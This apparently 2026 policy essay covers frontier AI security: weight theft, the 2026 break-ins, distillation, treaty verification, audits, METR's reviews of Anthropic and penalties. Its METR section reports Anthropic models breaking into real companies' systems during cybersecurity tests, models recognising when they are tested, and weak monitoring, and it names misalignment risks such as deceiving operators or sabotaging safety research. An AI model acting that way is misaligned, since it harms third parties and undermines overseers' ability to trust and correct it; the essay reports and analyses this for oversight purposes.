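*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that model weights are an attractive target because a thief who has them avoids the whole cost of training and needs only the model's architecture and some chips to run it. RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand word fragments. The developer can no longer see what the thief asks the model or cut off the thief's access. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

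RAND sorted defences into five security levels according to the attackers they should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel about protecting know-how, uses the same scale.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Typical size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
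| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

At level 2, a developer keeps its weights only on servers and never on staff computers. At level 3, it gives fewer people access and has them work through software that makes copying difficult. Level 4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the storage system. If the weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy them, which gives the security team time to notice.

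Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no company had reached level 3. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. Companies don't publish their levels, so both are outside estimates. By either estimate, most developers could not reliably stop a standard operation by a leading intelligence service. RAND thought the top countries could run more than 100 such operations a year.

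### The 2026 break-ins

Outsiders and one employee got past security at Anthropic or OpenAI in at least four incidents in 2026. No public evidence shows that any of them took a model's weights.

The first involved Mythos, the model that Anthropic withheld from general release in April. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced its plan, and kept using the model regularly. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* explained that they guessed the model's web address and got in through a contractor's systems. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The group could use the model but did not have the model file, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

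In July, researchers from the start-up Hacktron AI gained access to OpenAI's internal code repository through its public forum. They were taking part in an OpenAI programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* reports that they proposed a harmless change to the code as proof, then stopped, and that they say they did not study or download the code. According to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026), three people did this in under 72 hours with less than $3,000 of AI use.

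In October, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November.

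Later that month the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that it had entered Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems through flaws in other companies' software. It reached salary records, meeting transcripts and internal messages, but not source code or model weights. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's staff had failed for several days before their AI agents got in. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of this activity before Cathedral reported it, and accused Cathedral of exaggerating the security implications. Each company has an interest in its own account, since Cathedral sells cybersecurity and Anthropic benefits from appearing secure.

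Both companies seem to guard their weights better than their ordinary business systems. But the incidents are weak evidence that the weights are safe, because researchers who look for flaws stop once they have demonstrated one, while a spy would keep going. The Hacktron attack also cost about as much as the attacks that a level 2 defence should stop. RAND set the attack budgets for these levels in 2024, and AI agents now let a small team do much more with the same money.

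Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that valuable methods can leak in a short conversation. A recorder in a meeting room could capture a description of a better training method, though not terabytes of weights. Better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a rival that stole enough of them could save years of work and many chips. The main remedy they propose is to divide the knowledge so that few employees know all of it. At the two highest levels, this would mean restricting researchers' travel and communication, which companies competing for staff will be slow to do.

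### Distillation by foreign developers

A rival can distill a model without a break-in by opening accounts and collecting the model's answers. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this on an industrial scale, with over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily match. A limit on how often one account can query a model, which RAND includes at level 3, would not stop someone with thousands of accounts.

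Training on these answers needs few chips. If each answer contained 2,000 word fragments, 16 million answers would contain 32 billion. Training takes about six operations per weight for each fragment, so training a model that uses 100 billion weights on all of them would take about 2 × 10^22 operations. That is roughly a five-thousandth of the threshold in the state laws. But the rival must first train a good base model, which chip controls can make harder.

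The dispute grew in July, when White House science office head Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop its Kimi K3 model. TechCentral's *Beijing warns of retaliation over US threats to Chinese AI firms* reports that he accused Moonshot of switching access methods to avoid detection. Moonshot attributed the model's performance to original architectural changes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations. China's commerce ministry replied that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*.

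In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory on distillation that accused six Chinese firms. China's foreign ministry dismissed it as smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

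Anthropic's figures come from its own records, which outsiders cannot check. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents is better public evidence, because Chinese organisations wrote the documents themselves. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that distillation has spread from universities into industry, with software to automate it and specialist workers to prepare the training material. The review supports the claim that Chinese developers widely distil American models, but it does not settle whether Moonshot used fraudulent accounts or how much distilling Claude contributed to Kimi K3.

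Distillation is not illegal in itself, although it can breach a company's terms of service. Anthropic can close accounts, but it would struggle to enforce a contract against people in another country who gave false names. At talks in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Sanctions could make it harder for Moonshot to buy chips for its next model, but they would not remove anything its current model has learned.

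### Open weights

A company that publishes its model's weights gives up control of the model on purpose. A website can delete its copy and a court can order the developer to stop distributing the model, but people who have already downloaded it can still run it offline and share it. Ansari adds that the developer cannot patch these copies, and that users can remove or forge the data that shows where a model came from. RAND saw no value in guarding particular copies of a model once it is public. A rule can therefore control everyone's access to a model only before its release.

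In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese. They trail the best publicly available closed models by some months, and the models that leading developers keep internal by more. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model released on 1 December, passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*. Running Ergo on the test cost a tenth as much.

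If open models were eight months behind, anyone with enough chips could in December run a model with an ability that Anthropic withheld from the public in April. Defenders can use those months to fix the flaws such a model would find. But a law that binds only American developers cannot lengthen the delay, because Chinese companies decide when to publish their own weights.

American companies are also building on Chinese open-weight models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the trend, naming Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, the chairs called the practice a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure,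 and building up American open models.

The government could enforce such a ban fairly well, since it knows who its contractors are and they want to keep their contracts. The ban would protect contractors from any hidden flaw in a Chinese model, but it would not stop an attacker from downloading the same model. Nobody could recall an American open-weight model after its release, either.

### How governments could check an agreement

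An agreement between governments could limit training abroad as well as at home, if each government could check that the others were complying. It would do little about weights that are already public or stolen, because a small number of chips can run them. It could more realistically target the large training runs behind each new generation of models.

Suppose the parties agree to give notice before any training run above 10^27 operations. Inspectors could combine six kinds of evidence:

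1. Declared sites. Each government lists its large data centres, its chips and its planned training runs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a version in which cloud companies confirm that a developer has given notice before they supply the computing power.
2. Chip accounting. Inspectors compare each country's list with manufacturers' sales records. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, so most of the records start with one company.
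3. Inspections. Inspectors visit sites and count the chips. Belfield describes a proposal to send calculations to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with a run that nobody declared.
4. Remote sensing. Satellites look for the heat of undeclared data centres, and analysts study electricity use.
5. Interviews. Inspectors question engineers and technicians separately, then compare their answers with each other and with the site's records.
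6. Whistleblowers. Employees can report secret work directly to the inspectors. In a country that treats this as treason, protecting them would probably have to include asylum abroad for their families too.

No method of detecting violations is reliable alone. Chip accounting would be incomplete from the start, because smugglers have already moved several hundred thousand chips that even honestly kept records would omit. A developer could also rent chips in a country outside the agreement. Satellites would be best at finding the largest projects. Belfield expected that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, possible by 2030, would need five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. But a run of 10^26 operations would need only 14 megawatts, about as much as a large factory, if it used 10,000 H100 chips for four months and each drew 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

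Developers may eventually be able to train advanced models without one big site. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the frontier.

### Why several weak checks can work

Suppose a government hides a training run, and four checks each have a 30% chance of finding it. Each check then has a 70% chance of missing it. If the checks are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 76%.

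Inspectors should choose checks that fail for different reasons, even if some are individually weak, because one act of concealment can defeat several checks at once. A government that put smuggled chips in an undeclared building could defeat both chip accounting and the inspections of declared sites. Only two checks would remain, perhaps satellites and whistleblowers, and the chance of discovery would fall to 51%. If the building were also underground and cooled by a river, only whistleblowers might remain, and the chance would fall to 30%.

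At a 76% chance of discovery, a government that cares only about the average result would cheat if success were worth more than about three times what it would lose by getting caught. At 51%, success would only have to be worth slightly more than the loss. A government that believed the first country to build a much stronger AI system would dominate the others might cheat even at 76%.

Combining checks also increases false alarms. If each of the four checks wrongly flags 5% of honest sites, together they flag almost 19%. An alarm should lead to another inspection, with penalties only for confirmed violations.

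### The tools that treaties need most

Ansari also rated how well each mechanism would suit a treaty. A treaty between rivals needs evidence that stays reliable even when a government is trying to cheat. Most of the tools that would provide it, such as on-chip meters and proofs of training, are among the least mature. Physical inspections are an exception, since they work now and suit a treaty well.

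In a proof of training, the developer saves copies of the weights at regular intervals and records the data used in between. The developer also gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, so it cannot change the copies later. The inspectors then choose a few intervals at random, repeat the training and check that the result matches the next saved copy. Researchers have not shown that such proofs are secure against a determined cheat. A proof of training also does not rule out another run on chips the developer never declared.

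Repeating the training could expose the developer's secrets, so one proposal is to do it on computers both sides trust. The UN board suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together. It also suggests fitting existing data centres with power meters and network monitors that detect tampering. These would measure how much energy the chips use and how they communicate, but not what they compute.

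The board's brief, which presents its members' views and not the UN's, reports that experts disagree very widely about hardware checks between states. Optimists think engineers could have them in production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars. The most pessimistic estimate is "total impossibility". Ansari expects that some time between about 2032 and 2036, chip production will stop being concentrated enough to impose new hardware.

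No chip is likely to withstand tampering by a state laboratory, so Ansari would settle for hardware that is tamper-evident, meaning it shows when someone has interfered with it, rather than tamper-proof. A government would have to alter a great many chips to hide a large run, so inspectors could rely on a sample. If the government had altered 5% of a site's chips and inspectors took apart 60 at random, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, provided that the alterations were visible. The government would not know in advance which chips the inspectors would pick.

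Sampling works badly against a flaw inserted in every chip at the factory, because the altered chips all match. Each side would therefore need to inspect the designs and the manufacturing, which is why the UN board wants several countries to audit the hardware and software.

### Enforcers in centralised states

Some treaty proposals depend on national regulators that are independent of politicians and have the power to halt training and revoke licences. Critics argue that this would not work in centralised one-party states such as China, where the regulator answers to the same leadership that might want to cheat. Local officials may also protect a company that brings investment and prestige. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry. This changed only when Beijing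 sent its own inspectors.

Central inspectors help if the central government wants to comply, but not if it is the one cheating. Treaty designers could instead rely on what foreign inspectors can measure directly. International inspectors work alongside China's nuclear regulators, even though those regulators are not independent of the Communist Party either. Enforcers' lack of independence is a milder problem in democracies. The US administration's reported delays in adding Chinese companies to the Entity List suggest that its enforcers do not act independently of foreign policy.

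### What nuclear inspection teaches

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) combines accounts of nuclear material with inspections, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images, which supports the case for overlapping checks. Mauricio Baker, a researcher Ansari quotes, argues that preparation could reduce the difficulties of checking compliance with an AI treaty to "levels that were successfully managed in nuclear arms control". AI chips even have an advantage over nuclear goods because their supply chain is more concentrated. Belfield found that many of its steps involve only one to three companies, while each of the controlled nuclear goods has between six and 59 manufacturers.

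Belfield proposes a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only countries that accept its safeguards could import the most advanced chips. This would give importers a reason to join and comply, but it would have less influence on a country that can make good chips itself.

Inspection is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear material is radioactive, so detectors can find it at a border, but a smuggled chip looks like any other electronics. Each additional bomb also needs more material, while a developer can copy a finished model for almost nothing. Inspectors who discover a secret stock of uranium can account for it and seal it, but if they discover a secret model, they may never find out how many copies exist. Nuclear inspection also took decades to build and still has gaps, and AI is changing much faster.

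### A trial with hidden training runs

The most useful trial would test whether inspectors can find a training run that somebody is hiding. Two allied governments could run the first one. Each would declare several data centres and give a separate team about 1,000 chips, a budget and three months to conceal a run. Inspectors from the other country would search for it using any check that doesn't require new chip designs. Some teams would train nothing, so that the organisers could count false alarms.

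The organisers would record which check found each run, and whether one trick defeated several checks. If inspectors found 30 of 40 hidden runs, the true detection rate would probably lie between about 60% and 90%. Allies would not hide their work as skilfully as a rival's intelligence service, so the rate under a real treaty would probably be lower. The trial should count a run as a failure if inspectors find it only after training has finished, because by then the developer could have copied the weights to another country.

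## Can outsiders tell whether a developer complies?

An auditor of a frontier developer knows where to look, unlike a treaty inspector, who might have to search a whole country for a training run. But the auditor still has to work out whether the company's account of its own work is true. Illinois will not require audits until 2028. Until then, the best evidence comes from audits in other fields and from reviews that AI companies have agreed to.

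### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution and reports to the state regulator. The factory normally chooses and pays the auditor, as a developer will in Illinois. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether a different arrangement would produce more honest reports. Their experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. About half the plants, chosen at random, came under new rules:

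1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not look for a lenient one.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant.
3. A separate team visited a random sample of the plants soon afterwards and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

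The other plants kept the old system. Their auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. The false readings clustered just below the legal limit. This suggests that carelessness alone doesn't explain them, since careless errors would have fallen on both sides of the limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions followed a bell curve, that cut would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Honesty changed much more than pollution, which makes sense because an honest report reduces pollution only if the plant expects the regulator to act on it.

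This is unusually good evidence that auditors' incentives matter, because the plants in the two groups differed only by chance. But the researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much a central pool would achieve without the spot checks. Illinois has not adopted a central pool or spot checks.

Other parts of the Gujarat system would be harder to copy. Inspectors can measure a chimney's emissions in milligrams and compare the result with a legal limit, and a second team can repeat the measurement a few weeks later. Many promises in a safety framework have no such number. To repeat a test of a dangerous ability, a second team would also need the exact version of the model, the original test settings and any safeguards that were running, and developers replace all of these often.

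Random assignment also needs enough auditors. If only three organisations can audit a frontier model, the same few people will keep auditing the same few companies, whoever assigns them. The fixed fee would still help, because an auditor would not lose income by annoying a developer.

### Hiring software in New York City

New York City has tried requiring disclosure from many more companies. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for racial and sex bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

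The audit is a fairly simple comparison of selection rates. Suppose a tool selects 40 of every 100 men who apply and 30 of every 100 women. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.75. Under a long-standing federal guideline, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. But the city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a poor result and keep using the tool.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found posted audit reports from only 18 (about 5%) and posted notices to candidates from only 13 (about 3%).

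These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score and the interview equal weight doesn't have to post an audit. Someone looking at the employer's website can't tell how the employer weighs the score, or whether it uses a tool at all.

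Outsiders can learn little about the compliance rate from the study because they don't know how many of the 391 employers the law covered. If it covered 30% of them, about 117 should have posted an audit, and only 15% of those did. If it covered 5%, about 20 should have posted one, and nearly all of them did.

Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. They have a reason to decide that it doesn't. A published audit that shows bias could help a rejected candidate sue, so a company's lawyers may advise that breaking the posting rule is safer than obeying it. The audits that companies do publish are therefore likely to be the favorable ones.

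New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has legal powers, but it did not do much better than students with web browsers. New York State's comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one breach. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff found 17 potential breaches. Some of these may not be actual breaches, since the comptroller's staff had the same trouble establishing which tools the law covers, but that alone does not explain so wide a gap.

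The department also relied heavily on complaints. Candidates rarely know that software has screened them, so they are unlikely to complain about it. The comptroller also found faults in how the city handled the complaints it received. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

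The frontier AI laws avoid part of this problem. There are few large developers, they are well known, and New York will require them to register. If one of them published no safety framework, the state would notice within days. But incident reports could have the same problem as the hiring audits. If the state's emergency office received no reports, that could mean either that nothing had happened or that nobody thought they had to report it.

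### Scoring companies on their promises

Researchers can also compare what companies promised with what they have publicly disclosed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments that leading companies made to the Biden administration in 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%.

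The companies did worst on protecting model weights. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the company had published nothing that earned a point. The company may still protect its weights, and it may have good reasons not to describe its defences to thieves. So the scores measure openness more than conduct. They are still useful, because when a company could easily document a promise and doesn't, that is some evidence about its conduct. An auditor with access to the security team could find out which of the 11 zeros reflect silence and which reflect weak security.

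A company can also improve its score by promising less. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI has criticised Anthropic for dropping a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. He also says that the separate framework Anthropic wrote for legal compliance is weaker than its main safety policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility. He may be right that rigid promises become outdated, but a scorer who checks only whether a company kept its current promises would miss the dropped commitment.

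### What METR could see at Anthropic

Anthropic has given outsiders more access than public documents provide, and METR's reviews of the company show how useful that access is. The main reviews examined Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page document published in August that covers the company's models from February to July. One part argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend, was low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, points out that the previous edition had put this risk at "very low".

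METR's first review of this edition came out in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the risk report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change any conclusions while the company was checking the review.

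They agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Models' capabilities are growing quickly, so the conclusion will stop holding if the safeguards don't improve as well.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that the company's methods give the answer "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. An answer of "low" would then reduce the chance of high risk only from 10% to about 9%, so hundreds of pages of careful argument would barely change the reader's estimate. Models also sometimes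 recognise that they are being tested, so good test results are weaker evidence of how they behave in real use.

The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, METR thought that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even someone who read the whole public version would therefore have overestimated the monitoring.

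An earlier review had shown that documents alone can reveal mistakes. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR accepted the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said that later evidence about the model had persuaded it, and that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report.

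### More access, more redactions

METR received much more information for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Between 12 August and 29 October, it received benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training, and it interviewed researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

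In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But the access led METR to think that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research.

The public and private versions of the August report help explain how outsiders could have missed this. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence was arguably true, and an auditor could not easily have called it false. METR suggested, reasonably, that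 "roughly two" would have been more informative.

This time the public could see much less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, but not what Anthropic had removed. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

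McCandlish has a point, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research would work against the goal of making AI safer. But as a result, readers have to take much of the thorough November assessment on trust, whereas they could see all of the October review, which was thin. A regulator could reduce this trade-off by reading the unredacted version in confidence, which the FRONTIER Act would allow.

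*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has, and its social ties to the companies would disqualify a financial auditor. METR discloses that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access to their models.

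METR's findings count against the suspicion that it is lenient with Anthropic. It published the news about the threshold in the month when Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public, a very inconvenient time for the company. But Gyges is right about authority. A company that can veto a review can also keep a bad one secret, so published reviews may not be typical. METR's findings also come from a company that volunteered. Google, Meta and OpenAI took part alongside Anthropic in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but no law required them to.

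Preparing for outside review also led Anthropic, by chance, to an incident that its own search had missed. In July, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

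A developer can be honest about what it knows and still be wrong about whether it complies. Anthropic's staff found the fourth incident because they had to prepare files for METR, which had not yet looked at anything. The August risk report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to guard against chemical and biological misuse, which the company had not noticed earlier.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

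Even an auditor with every document can be unable to tell whether a developer complied with its safety framework if the framework is unclear. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its framework. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level and was applying the label as a precaution.

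Within days a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which requires a large developer to follow its published framework. Fortune (2026) set out the two readings of the text:

- The Midas Project's reading: a High rating in cybersecurity is enough to require extra safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its operators or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI released the model without them, so it broke its framework and therefore the law.
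- OpenAI's reading: the extra safeguards apply only if a model combines High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, so it owed no extra safeguards.

Nobody disputed the rating or that the safeguards were absent. The only legal question was whether one condition was enough to trigger the duty or both were needed. OpenAI conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report released with the model.

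Some suspicion is warranted when a developer clarifies its framework while releasing a product that the clarification excuses. SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. That rule applied if OpenAI's explanation changed the meaning of the text, but not if it only explained what the text had always meant. An auditor could look for internal messages from before the release to see how staff had understood the clause, which would be much better evidence than either side's later reading.

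Even on OpenAI's reading, somebody had to judge the model's autonomy. The company had no definitive test for it and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' opinions. It had assumed the worst without proof for the cybersecurity rating, but it did not do the same for autonomy.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the state does not appear to have announced any decision since. Its November lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the attack on Hugging Face and relies on other laws. If a court heard the Codex complaint, it might well hesitate to fine OpenAI under SB 53 for breaching a sentence that could reasonably be read in two ways. That gives developers a reason to write ambiguously. OpenAI has since published a separate framework for legal compliance, so a similar dispute today would concern that document instead.

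There is a similar dispute over Anthropic's threshold for automated research. In November, Anthropic decided that its new model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold. thezvi strongly rejects that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, and reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR also thinks the company appears to have crossed it.

METR's estimates are consistent with AI having either more or less than doubled Anthropic's rate of progress. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI caused roughly 80% of the increase. AI alone would then account for a speed-up of about 1.8. But the team would not have been surprised by an overall figure of 1.3 or 3, which would put AI's part at about 1.2 or 2.6 at the same 80% share. The developer can decide which quantity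 to measure, how to measure it and what to do when the range of estimates includes the threshold, unless the framework specifies these things.

### What would settle the question

States could repeat the Gujarat experiment with AI companies before the Illinois audits begin. There are too few large developers to divide into two groups, so the experiment would have to divide their promises instead. A state could, for example, take 200 specific promises from the developers' frameworks. For a random 100, the developer would choose and pay the auditor who checks compliance. For the rest, the state would assign the auditor and pay from a pool funded by all the developers. A third team with full access to records and staff would then recheck all 200.

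If the developers' auditors wrongly passed 30 promises and the state's wrongly passed 10, the gap would be 20 percentage points, give or take about 11. The real uncertainty would be somewhat larger, because promises from the same company tend to succeed or fail together. A gap that size would still be a strong argument against letting developers choose their auditors. If the two groups of auditors did equally well, legislators could keep the Illinois system and spend the money on training more auditors.

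The third team could miss things too, so the organisers should also plant some breaches. This would be the only part of the trial in which anyone knew the right answer for certain. With a developer's agreement, the organisers could alter copies of its records, for example by moving the date of a safety test to after the model's release, and count how many changes the auditors caught.

Before anyone checks compliance, two auditors should separately read each promise and write down what would count as breaking it. This exercise would have shown within an afternoon that the Codex clause was too ambiguous to check. If the auditors disagreed about 60 of the 200 promises, no amount of access would show whether the developers had kept those 60, so the state should first ask the developers to rewrite them.

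## Can penalties and courts deter the largest developers?

If an auditor finds that a developer released a model without the tests its safety framework promised, the finding will change the developer's behaviour only when the consequences outweigh what it gained by skipping them. The fines in American state laws are usually too small to deter the largest companies, though European fines are large enough on paper. American courts can also order a company to change how it works, which may worry it more than a fine, but the main test of that power, California's suit against OpenAI, is only weeks old.

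### When breaking a rule pays

A company that cares only about money will comply if the chance of a penalty (p) times the size of the penalty (F) exceeds what it would gain by breaking the rules (G), or p × F > G.

Assume the gain is $20 million, which is modest for a leading developer. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $960 million a week, so releasing a model a week early would bring in roughly $20 million if it raised that week's sales by 2%.

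- A single fine of $1 million cannot deter this breach. Even if the company were certain to pay, it would still be $19 million better off.
- A fine of $1 million a day for 30 days comes to $30 million. It deters if the chance of a penalty is above 67%.
- A fine of 3% of $50 billion in revenue comes to $1.5 billion. It deters if the chance is above about 1.3%.

These results depend heavily on the gain. If an early release won the company $2 billion of business, even the $1.5 billion fine would not deter it.

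### The maximum penalties

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Chance of a penalty needed to deter a $20 million breach |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Even certainty is not enough for one violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Even certainty is not enough for one violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation | Even certainty is not enough for a first violation |
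| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 1.3%, if turnover is $50 billion |
| Great American AI Act draft | $1 million per violation per day | 67% if the breach lasts 30 days, 5.5% if it lasts a year |

The figure for the federal draft comes from Broadband Breakfast. The FRONTIER Act, which took over the draft's safety rules, would also allow criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

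California's penalty depends on how a court counts violations. The clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, covers a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. It sets a maximum fine "per violation" without defining a violation. If a developer skipped 30 promised tests and a court treated each as a separate violation, the fine could reach $30 million. The developer would argue that skipping the tests was a single decision and should count as one violation.

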